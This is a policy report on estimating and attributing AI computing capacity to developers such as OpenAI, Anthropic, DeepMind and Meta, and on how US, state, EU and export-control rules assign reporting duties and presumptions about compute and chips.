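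The entire gap could have an innocent explanation. If the 1.9 gigawatts referred to facility power, and overhead added about 16% to the power of the computing equipment, the estimate would fall to roughly 1.5 million. That overhead is near the bottom of the range the analysts considered.

Differences in what counts as OpenAI's capacity could matter more than errors in measuring it. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own business, and the estimate probably leaves that capacity out. It may be as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity, or about 436,000 H100e. An agency would need to know whether the declaration covered those chips before treating any difference from the estimate as suspicious.

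Setting the trigger at the edge of the interval would still produce false alarms. If the model is sound, the true figure has a one-in-twenty chance of falling below the interval, and an honest developer in that position would appear to be hiding chips. With five honest developers and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23%.

### A rival's memo and a campus in Indiana

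Anthropic had published no power figure for 2025, so Epoch AI relied on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor has reasons to distort such a number, and the analysts allow for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. They estimate that Anthropic's mix of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips supplied about 865 H100e per megawatt, which leads to a median of 1.19 million H100e.

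Spending matches estimated power capacity less closely for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but its power capacity was about three-quarters of OpenAI's, according to the memo. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Google's and Amazon's chips. The gap may also reflect a difference in accounting.

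The location of chips is better evidence of who uses them. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equal to 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. Many press reports say it was built for Anthropic, so the analysts write that they can "presume Anthropic is the sole or predominant user". They are more hesitant about an Amazon site in Mississippi, with around 200,000 H100e, because fewer sources connect it with Anthropic.

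This is an informal version of a presumption that a rule might adopt. It is stronger than the presumption for the imagined region because the fact that triggers it connects a named developer to a particular site. Amazon could confirm or refute it from its customer records.

### Laboratories inside larger companies

Neither Google nor Meta publishes how much of its fleet it allots to its AI laboratory.

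For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69% of them were in operation, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud in 2025. Some of the Cloud half also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses, so the analysts estimate DeepMind's share of each half separately:

DeepMind's share = (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

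Multiplying 3.42 million by 0.46 gives about 1.58 million. Google's statement supports the 0.50, but the analysts say the 0.35 and 0.57 involve "significant guesswork". The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that 40% of Google's capacity went to DeepMind's training alone. Adding DeepMind's consumer products makes that estimate hard to reconcile with an even split between Cloud and everything else.

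Meta also uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. The analysts attribute a median of 52% of Meta's 1.72 million operational H100e to its AI laboratory, with a range from about a third to four-fifths, and describe that choice as "vibe-sy". A small allowance for rented chips brings the laboratory's estimated total to 996,000 H100e.

A rule that attributed a parent company's whole fleet to its laboratory would have credited DeepMind with more than twice its estimated capacity. The error would be about 1.8 million H100e, more than OpenAI's estimated capacity. Google could correct the error from its internal records, so the rule would at least put the burden of answering on the right corporate group. But those records would have to show how the use of shared machines was divided among training, research and finished products, and Google may not track this.

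### The half that the leaders did not use

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were in operation if installation took one quarter. On that basis, the five developers had 38% of operating capacity. The article concluded that they probably had less than half, and that OpenAI alone had 10–15%.

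If installation took two quarters, only about 12 million H100e would have been working, and the same medians would come to 51% of that. The actual share would be lower, because a longer lag would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory. The five therefore probably used less than half.

The remaining capacity had many uses. Other developers train language models, cloud companies run freely downloadable ones for customers, and AI work in biology, robotics, image generation and recommendation also needs chips. On the central estimate, a regulator who assumed that an unidentified chip belonged to one of the five leaders would be wrong more often than right, even without having to say which one. The later discussion of accuracy considers whether such shares are a sensible starting point for a particular accusation.

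Subtracting the users' total from the owners' total would also mislead, because the two datasets count chips at different stages. The owner dataset counts most chips when the manufacturer records the sale, when they may still be with a company that assembles servers. The user dataset counts working capacity. If the lag between the two stages was one quarter, about 4 million H100e had been sold but were not yet working at the end of 2025. CoreWeave once reported that installation took about three months, then cut that to weeks. In early 2025, however, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months.

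### A developer's model on a cloud company's chips

Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models directly or through a cloud company. When a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, for example, the model runs on Amazon's chips and Amazon bills the bank. The bank, Amazon and Anthropic could each count as the user of those chips.

Anthropic and OpenAI account differently for sales of their models through cloud companies. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic books all of this revenue as its own, pays for the computing and records the cloud company's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20% share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosted, and did not pay for the computing. It stopped receiving a share after a renegotiation in April 2026. The analysts follow the companies' accounts, so in the September dataset they include the chips that run these hosted models in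 Anthropic's total but do not try to add them to OpenAI's.

OpenAI has estimated that its accounting method would have cut $8 billion from Anthropic's $30 billion annualised revenue in early 2026. Attributing capacity according to who books the revenue would give two developers different totals for the same activity, and a new contract could change a developer's total even if no chips moved.

Sales hosted by cloud partners seem to use a modest share of Anthropic's capacity. The partners received $360 million in revenue shares in 2025, which suggests that hosted sales were roughly $1 billion and used about 10% of its capacity. This estimate replaces the May article's figure of roughly 25%. Hosted sales have since grown, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that these sales supplied 48% of its revenue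 in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the same prospectus that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing bill. If hosted and direct sales need the same computing per dollar, hosting would account for at most about 13% of that bill.

For a rule about training, who controls the chips would be a more useful test than who books the revenue from them. A developer may be unable to move hosted capacity to its own research, because the cloud company operates the machines. If so, the developer cannot use those chips to hide a training run, regardless of which company books the revenue. Billing records can also mislead, because the cloud company's invoice names the customer, such as a bank, and may not mention Anthropic.

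### When the landlord is a competitor

Companies that compete in AI also rent capacity to each other. Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent 110,000 SpaceX chips (perhaps 280,000 H100e) for $920 million a month from October 2026. Reflection, the developer of the Beam model, has a smaller contract.

In mid-2026 SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million remained available to SpaceXAI after the Anthropic deal. Google's contract would reduce that to roughly 800,000, before counting new construction. Attributing all of SpaceX's chips to SpaceXAI would then overstate its capacity by about 600,000 H100e, which is more than its entire Colossus capacity at the end of 2025.

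Several of these companies also have more than one relationship with the same developer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and that both companies and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. A payment from Amazon to Anthropic could therefore be an investment or the proceeds of Claude sales, and a payment from Anthropic to Amazon could be rent or a reseller's fee. An investigator would have to read the contract before treating either payment as evidence of who used a chip.

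Even lease payments do not show that a developer used the capacity it rented. Anthropic has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's prospectus describes computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not break it down by chip type or power, according to Tom's Hardware. A regulator could learn from it what Anthropic spends, but not which machines trained which model.

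### Joint projects and pooled training

A project's name can be a poor guide to who owns it. As far as Epoch AI's analysts know, neither OpenAI nor the Stargate joint venture it helped announce in January 2025 has an ownership stake in Stargate Abilene. Outside investors will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data centre. Such arrangements finance the building and the chips, but they do not necessarily give investors any say over what runs there.

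Joint development is different because the participants may all influence the model. SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026, and the Cursor and SpaceXAI teams build models together. Epoch AI expects to combine their capacity in future editions. Combining it makes sense when measuring the capacity behind a shared model, but whether to do so would again be in question for a model that Cursor built alone.

Training can also pool chips from many owners, as it did for Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Its training probably used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. By the usual approximation, a model of that size would need about 230 trillion training tokens to reach that total, nearly ten times as many as Beam's first stage of training used.

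A larger run organised in the same way would test an attribution rule. Suppose fifty contributors each supply 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a run of 10²⁶. If the rule applies to each contributor separately, nobody comes near the threshold. If it attributes the whole run to every contributor, the records will show fifty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP when there was only one. The rule could instead make the organiser responsible for the total, but the organiser may own no chips and may not know who is behind each contributor's account.

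*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), a paper on how rules should add up the cost and computation behind a model, uses a definition of developer that can include several legal entities. Under it, two subsidiaries could not avoid a threshold by each doing half of a training run. SpaceXAI and Cursor could count as one developer for a model they built together, and the fifty contributors might count as one for theirs.

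Deciding where the group should end is difficult. Amazon owns roughly 9% of Anthropic, supplies much of its capacity and resells its models. If those ties made Amazon part of the developer, millions of chips that Amazon rents to other customers could enter Anthropic's total. A safer definition would start with a particular model and include an entity only for the computation it contributed to that model. This would settle whose contributions to add together, but not which member of the group must answer for a particular chip. A contributor with eight chips could reasonably produce its own logs, but not those of the other forty-nine contributors.

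### Counting the same chip twice

Leasing naturally leads to double counting because both parties can truthfully report the same chip. If SpaceX and Anthropic both declare the 276,000 H100e at Colossus 1, an agency that adds the declarations will record 552,000.

Overcounting gets worse when chips are leased through longer chains, as when Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again. If the smaller company, Microsoft and the final customer all declare the same 100,000 chips, the register will show 300,000. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by counting chips only under their owner or operator, not again under their tenants. That works for a world total, but it omits the user's name, which is necessary for an attribution rule.

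Double-counting chips can make unexplained capacity look larger or smaller than it is, depending on where it occurs. The mistake with Oracle's chips inflated the estimate and so created a gap, whereas duplicate declarations hide one. In the imagined region, companies had declared 200,000 chips against an estimate of 300,000, and the large developer had declared 120,000 of those. If 50,000 of the other 80,000 were the developer's chips declared again by its cloud provider, the companies would have declared only 150,000 distinct chips, and about 150,000 would be undeclared instead of 100,000.

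The agency could avoid counting leased chips twice by recording the ownership and use of each chip separately. An owner would declare the site, the number of chips and the tenant for each period, and the tenant would declare the chips it rents at that site in the same period and name their owner. Matching the two declarations would remove duplicates and expose more informative discrepancies, such as a provider reporting that it rents 50,000 chips to a developer that has declared 30,000.

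## Reporting thresholds in American and European law

An agency can match owners' declarations with tenants' only if the law requires both to declare. The United States drafted such a rule in 2024 but never put it into force. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted laws that also use computing power thresholds, but these laws regulate models and their developers and collect very little information about chips.

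A legal threshold can apply to a training run, a cluster or a company. A run threshold is based on the number of operations used to train one model, whichever machines performed them. A cluster threshold is based on the speed of a set of connected chips, even if nobody trains anything on them. Company thresholds are usually based on revenue and exempt small firms from the heavier duties. Of these, only a cluster threshold would lead to reports of hardware whose user is unknown.

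### The order of 2023 and the rule that never took effect

President Biden's executive order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set reporting thresholds for training runs and computing clusters. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered clusters within one data centre that had networking above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

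The run and cluster thresholds are roughly consistent, since a cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need about 29 days at 40% utilization to perform 10²⁶ operations. But a cluster a third as fast would need about three months, so a developer could carry out a reportable run on a cluster that nobody had to report.

The order did not specify a number format for the cluster threshold. The threshold is equivalent to about 51,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed or 101,000 at their 16-bit speed. If the 100,000 unexplained chips in the imagined region were H100s in one data centre, they would be nearly twice the threshold at 8-bit speed and just below it at 16-bit speed.

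In January 2024, Commerce began by sending a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) for quarterly reports. The proposal kept the figures of 10²⁶ and 10²⁰ and specified that the cluster figure excluded sparsity, but it still named no number format. It also dropped the condition that the machines share one data centre, so it would have covered clusters that span several buildings. It raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters that the order covered.

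The proposal applied to any "covered U.S. person", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law and their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is not a branch, so it could probably have trained a very large model in another country without reporting. The proposal also did not combine the training runs or chips of affiliated companies. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

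The proposal would have required separate reports for ownership and use. Developers would have reported "conducting" a training run, and cluster holders would have reported "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster. At Abilene, OpenAI would have reported its runs and Oracle the cluster. It is unclear whether OpenAI would also have had to report the cluster, because the proposal did not define possession, and a tenant with exclusive use of a site might have qualified. If such tenants had to report, the same chips would have entered the register twice; otherwise, the register would have listed cluster holders without their customers.

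Commerce could have filled that gap with follow-up questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. But the topics it listed, such as the security of the training process, the ownership of the trained model and safety test results, all concerned models. The proposal did not require the holder of a cluster to name its tenants.

Under one provision, a company that reported a run or a cluster would have had to sign a statement in each of the next seven quarters confirming that it had nothing further to report, or else report the new activity. If an agency later found undeclared chips under the company's control, it could have confronted the company with its false statement. Companies that had never reported anything would not have had this duty.

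The proposal also used computation as a stand-in for capability. The order defined a dual-use model partly by what it could do, but the proposed duty covered "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have had to report a model trained above that threshold even if it could show the model was harmless. Commerce could accept covering some harmless models because the only consequence was a questionnaire.

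In November 2024 the rule was still a proposal, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce issued a final rule, and the quarterly reports never began.

### What a cloud company knows about its customers

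A foreign developer renting American chips would usually have fallen outside the definition of a covered person, so the order dealt with this case through the cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan, under which American providers would have to run a customer identification programme for foreign customers, much as banks do, and tell the government when one of those customers trained a highly capable model. Commerce proposed identification rules in early 2024 but had not finalised them when Trump revoked the order. The proposal also rested on a January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity, which the revocation left in place.

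Under this scheme, the provider is responsible for its own records, and its reports would link a named customer to particular machines without relying on any presumption about the customer. The scheme would not have covered American customers. Heim and colleagues argue for extending identification to any customer who rents enough computing power to train a leading model.

Providers already collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses to identify customers, and they record the hardware each customer requests and the hours it runs in order to bill for it. Many also monitor power use and network traffic. A provider could probably use these records to recognise a large training run and estimate its size, although it could not normally inspect the customer's code or data.

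Heim and colleagues found that customers can fake much of their identifying information but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing records of hardware and hours. A provider therefore has stronger evidence of how much computing an account used than of who was behind it. For large customers, Heim and colleagues suggest the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's real owners. Few customers rent at this scale, so these checks are at least affordable.

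A developer with its own data centres has no outside compute provider to check on it. Heim and colleagues would count a company that supplies chips to itself as a compute provider, so it could not avoid reporting by calling its use internal. But the provider's report and the developer's would then come from the same company.

### One training run on four clouds

A developer that wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs about 32,500 H100s running in 16-bit format at 40% utilization. If it rents them all from one provider, that provider sees an unusually large customer and can calculate that the account had enough capacity to reach a 10²⁶ reporting threshold. If the developer instead splits the chips equally among four providers, each sees about 8,100 chips, enough for at most 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. All four could then keep accurate records and report honestly without the government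 learning of the run.

The scheme of Heim and colleagues is practical because providers can ignore nearly all their customers and examine only the largest. A developer that splits its computing use can appear too small to be examined. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also warns that a sufficiently motivated developer could evade cloud companies' checks in this way.

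Running one training job on four clouds at once is awkward because the sites must exchange results over links much slower than those inside a data centre. The developer could instead use the clouds in turn, renting all 32,500 chips from the first provider for about three weeks, saving the partly trained model, and continuing on the second provider's machines. No single provider would record more than a quarter of the computation, but each would see one customer using tens of thousands of connected chips, which Heim and colleagues consider a simple sign of large-scale training. A rule based on both cluster size and total computation would be more likely to catch this approach.

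Combined reporting would help with both. If every provider reported customers above, say, 10²⁵ operations a quarter and named each customer's ultimate parent company, an agency could add the four accounts together and find 10²⁶. The lower limit is essential because the agency can't add accounts that providers never report. Providers would also have to use the same reporting period and the same identifier for each corporate group, and mark capacity leased from one another so that the agency doesn't count it twice.

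The combined total would still be only an upper limit on the size of any training run, as Erben and colleagues note about estimates based on rented hardware. A company that served a popular chatbot from four clouds might rent as many chips as the developer with the secret run. The agency would have a good reason to ask this company for its training logs, which is more than it has in the imagined region. If the developer had opened the four accounts through shell companies that the providers failed to trace, the agency would see four separate small customers and would not know to add up their chips.

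Splitting a run across several clouds hides the evidence of it but does not necessarily change the developer's legal duties. A law that counts all the computation behind a model imposes the same obligations whether the developer used one cloud or four.

### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws count computation for each model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a more demanding bill from the same legislator in 2024, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

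New York and Illinois adopted laws much like it. Governor Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's act, but many of its main duties begin only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws but adds a compulsory audit by an independent third party.

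All three reserve their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is any person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with no revenue of its own would therefore qualify as large if it belonged to Google's parent company. An investor with a small stake would not ordinarily count as an affiliate, because it would not control the developer.

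The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts affiliates' revenue but does not expressly count their computation. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. If two subsidiaries of one company each contribute 6 × 10²⁵ operations to one model, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ makes it a frontier model, but on a literal reading neither subsidiary is a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, because SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

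New York's wording is harder to evade by dividing computing among several entities. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a person to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". Two subsidiaries could therefore count together as one developer, and perhaps so could fifty contributors to a pooled training run. New York would still have to show that they acted together, and renting chips in the same region would not by itself prove that.

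New York also collects information about who owns a developer. A large frontier developer must file a statement with a new state office and renew it at least every two years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement lists everyone who owns 5% or more, and former owners at that level from the past five years. For a publicly traded group, the threshold is 50%. An investigator who found an unfamiliar name on a cloud account could check it against these lists, but they would not include a shell company that the developer owned.

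The statutes of California and New York do not require developers to declare chips, clusters or the computation used for a model. The public report on a new frontier model includes its release date, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore comply fully without giving the state a figure for its computing capacity to compare with an estimate.

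The duties also depend on how many operations a developer used to train its model, which outsiders can hardly check. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider how far people other than the developer could verify whether a model or company is covered. This could lead to independent measurement. For now, the law does not cover a developer that puts its model at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the state would need other evidence to contradict that figure.

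SB 53 does shift the burden of proof in one place, its protection of whistleblowers. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that a protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate and independent reasons. This standard is demanding, but the developer made the decision and holds the personnel files. The burden also shifts only after the employee proves a link between this employer and this action, whereas the rule for the imagined region requires no such link.

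The rest of SB 53 leaves the ordinary burden of proof in place. Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only against a large frontier developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else may be responsible for an alleged harm.

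### Europe's presumption about a model

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (Article 51(2)). The Act classes such a model as one with systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and puts it on the European market, must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

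The European threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is a tenth of the American one. The imagined region's 100,000 unexplained chips would reach it in about three days if they were H100s training in 16-bit format at 40% utilization. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this much computation costs roughly $7 million.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues tried to work out when a developer knows it will meet the threshold. Three to twelve months before training, the developer has only a rough idea of the model's size. By the last two weeks before training, it has usually fixed the design and committed the machines, and Erben and colleagues recommend notification at that point. They think the supporting evidence should include the number and type of chips allotted to each phase of training. That would connect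 a named developer to particular hardware, and the Commission could compare the evidence with a cloud company's records.

Under Article 52(2), a provider can contest the classification by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that its model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The burden of persuasion is therefore on the provider, which has the model, its test results and the people who built it. But a provider that notifies before training has no finished model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest that it could compare the planned design with existing models, which seems weak evidence for an exception.

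More training computation has generally produced more capable models, but Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship has weakened. Developers now get better results from smaller models, and some models give better answers when they compute for longer. Sara Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, has argued that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues reply that thresholds work best for picking out the ten or twenty most advanced models, and that the Commission can classify a smaller model by other criteria. The provider's right to object covers large models that turn out to be unremarkable.

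Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the count covers computation meant to improve the model before release, such as the main training, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Synthetic data is hard to account for. A developer might generate a hundred answers and keep only the best, so the computation per example depends on how strict the filter was, as Erben and colleagues point out. They prefer to treat data generation as a separate process, partly because one dataset can serve several models. An investigator comparing a developer's chips with its declared training would therefore need to know which convention the developer followed.

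Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For an original trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. If the company cannot know or estimate the original amount, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model in this example would then become a provider only because the original developer had kept its figure secret. This disadvantages a company that may have no way to find out the original amount, although it does know how much computation its own modification took.

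When a consortium develops a model and puts it on the market, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, though depending on the case it can be the consortium itself. The coordinator of a pooled training run could therefore have to notify the Commission even if it owns none of the chips. Individual contributors would not become providers merely by supplying machines.

### Checking what European providers declare

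Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways a provider can break the reporting rules, which are understating the computation behind a model and failing to declare the model at all. The Commission could check for understatement by comparing an estimate based on the chips and their hours with one based on the model's size and training data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten as evidence of non-compliance. That margin is wide enough that the estimates could fall on opposite sides of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, at 5 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for example, without counting as evidence. A careful fraudster could also invent figures for chip-hours and training data that agree with each other.

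Cloud companies could supply an independent check, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues doubt that the Union could easily compel their operators to cooperate. They suggest a voluntary arrangement in which a developer asks its cloud company for records to prove its own compliance. This would benefit honest developers, but a developer could still leave out any account it wanted to hide.

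For undeclared models, Erben and colleagues propose customer identification, maps of large clusters and their owners, and reports from chip sellers on large sales. These would give the Commission a list of companies able to train a model above the threshold. The companies would be "likely candidates" for having trained or hosted one, which would be a reason to investigate them but well short of a finding that they had done so.

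Another of their methods starts from the finished model. Larger training runs tend to produce predictable gains in performance, so an investigator could use a model's test results to estimate how much computation its training probably needed. If a developer declared 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that performs like others trained with 5 × 10²⁵, the declared figure would look too low. The investigator would know from the outset which developer to suspect, because the model was released under its name. But the developer may have found a more efficient training method, as companies in this field compete to do. Even a correct result would show only that the developer used more computation than it declared, not which chips performed it.

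The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. It can request documents and information from a model's provider, evaluate the model, demand changes, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for incorrect or misleading answers. If it learns of a model with systemic risk that no provider has reported, it can classify the model on its own initiative. These powers apply to model providers, so for a data centre with no known model, the Commission would first have to work out whom to ask.

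### What the laws presume, and about whom

| Rule | Trigger | What the rule presumes or imposes | Who must answer | What evidence answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024, training runs | A run above 10²⁶ operations, under way or planned within six months | A duty to report | The US person conducting the run | Figures putting the run below the threshold |
| US proposal of 2024, clusters | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | A duty to report, with no finding about users | The US person that acquires, develops or possesses it | Specifications of the chips and network |
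| California, New York and Illinois | A model above 10²⁶ operations; for the heaviest duties, group revenue above $500 million | The status of frontier developer or large frontier developer | The developer | Training records and company accounts |
| SB 53, retaliation | Proof that a disclosure contributed to action against an employee | Retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise | The developer, as employer | Clear and convincing proof of independent reasons |
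| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | High-impact capabilities | The model's provider | Arguments about the model's specific characteristics |
| EU guidelines, modified models | A modified systemic-risk model whose original computation is unknown | A limit of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for becoming a provider | The company that modified it | The original figure, or an estimate of it |

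The European presumption concerns a model's capabilities, and the state thresholds determine a company's status. Both assume that someone has already linked the model to its developer. An error about capability might subject a harmless model to unnecessary tests, but the burden would at least fall on the company that built it.

None of these rules assigns unclaimed capacity to anyone. If the imagined region's 100,000 missing chips formed one large cluster, whoever acquired, developed or possessed it would have breached the American proposal by failing to report it. The developer renting 120,000 other chips nearby would have had no duty to explain the missing ones. The state laws and the AI Act would not apply until somebody identified a model trained on the missing chips, and the agency would still have to prove who had trained it.

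## American export rules that shift the burden of proof

Officials who enforce American export controls may know who bought an AI chip but not what it is for or who will use its computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has responded with presumptions. It adopted one in January 2025 for chips that a factory makes to another company's design, and another in November 2026 for sales to a data centre that does not reveal who rents its chips. In both cases, the burden of overcoming the presumption is on a company taking part in a particular sale. If the company cannot overcome it, it can apply for a licence.

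### Chips whose purpose a foundry cannot establish

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Some designers then have a separate packaging and testing company (an OSAT) turn the silicon into a finished product. Since October 2022, BIS has required a licence to send chips above a certain performance level to China, including many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A foundry in Taiwan therefore has to know how fast a customer's chip will be, possibly before the chip is finished.

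BIS first relied on warning signs, which it calls red flags. For example, a foundry had to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. For smaller chips, the foundry had little information except the designer's own description. BIS's general guidance lets exporters rely on what customers tell them unless a red flag obliges them to check.

The foundry rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), explains why designers' assurances were not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limit. A designer could order a chip just below that count and have an OSAT build it into a faster product that the foundry never saw. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might have a contract that barred it from examining the design file,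 and performance is hard to judge from a design file. BIS had also seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

Even if most designers are honest, one who planned to divert chips would have a motive to understate their performance, and the foundry could not tell that designer from the others. BIS therefore chose features that are easier to verify. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can check the number of transistors with the OSAT.

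According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule presumes that any logic chip made with a sufficiently advanced process belongs in the controlled category 3A090.a and that its designer made or marketed it for data centres. The presumption would initially cover both a phone processor and an AI chip made with the same advanced process. In January 2025, the foundry or OSAT therefore needed a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world, unless it could overcome the presumption.

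### Three ways to overcome the presumption

A foundry can overcome the presumption by showing that an approved company designed the chip. BIS initially listed 33 such companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Boeing. Other designers can apply to a committee of government agencies, which considers their compliance record, their ownership and their ability to prevent diversion. A rejected applicant faces no new licence requirement, because BIS did not want to discourage companies from applying.

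The second way is for authorized designers, who do not yet have that approval. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries whose export controls BIS broadly trusts. Neither they nor their ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. They must also give the foundry product names, quantities, a customer vetting form and other information, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. The questions on the form include whether a freight company appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying, and an unresolved "yes" is a red flag.

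BIS meant this status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would also have had to apply for approval, and its authorized status would have lapsed 180 days after the application. BIS (2026) postponed the change a few days before that date.

The remaining way to overcome the presumption is with evidence about the chip itself. BIS initially approved 24 chip packagers (OSATs), including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, that can provide this evidence by stating the finished product's transistor count. An unknown designer of a small, harmless chip could therefore rely on a trusted packager's statement. According to National Law Review (2026), some foundries can also attest to the finished chip themselves.

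The foundry can get all this evidence because it knows its customer and its manufacturing process, and it deals with the company that does the packaging. BIS gave a similar reason for routing the quarterly reports through foundries. Only a few foundries can make such chips, they work with many designers, and they are "best positioned to provide information". If the presumption is wrong, the foundry has to do paperwork or apply for a licence, which may delay a sale. An honest designer can suffer more, because it may lose its place in the factory's schedule to a competitor already on the approved list.

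### What changed for foundries in November 2026

The rule of November 2026 removed both forms of attestation for some designers. These are designers located, or with an ultimate parent, in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or in any of three groups of countries that already faced chip controls. National Law Review writes that the foundry must generally show that such a designer is approved or authorized; a transistor count from a trusted OSAT is no longer enough.

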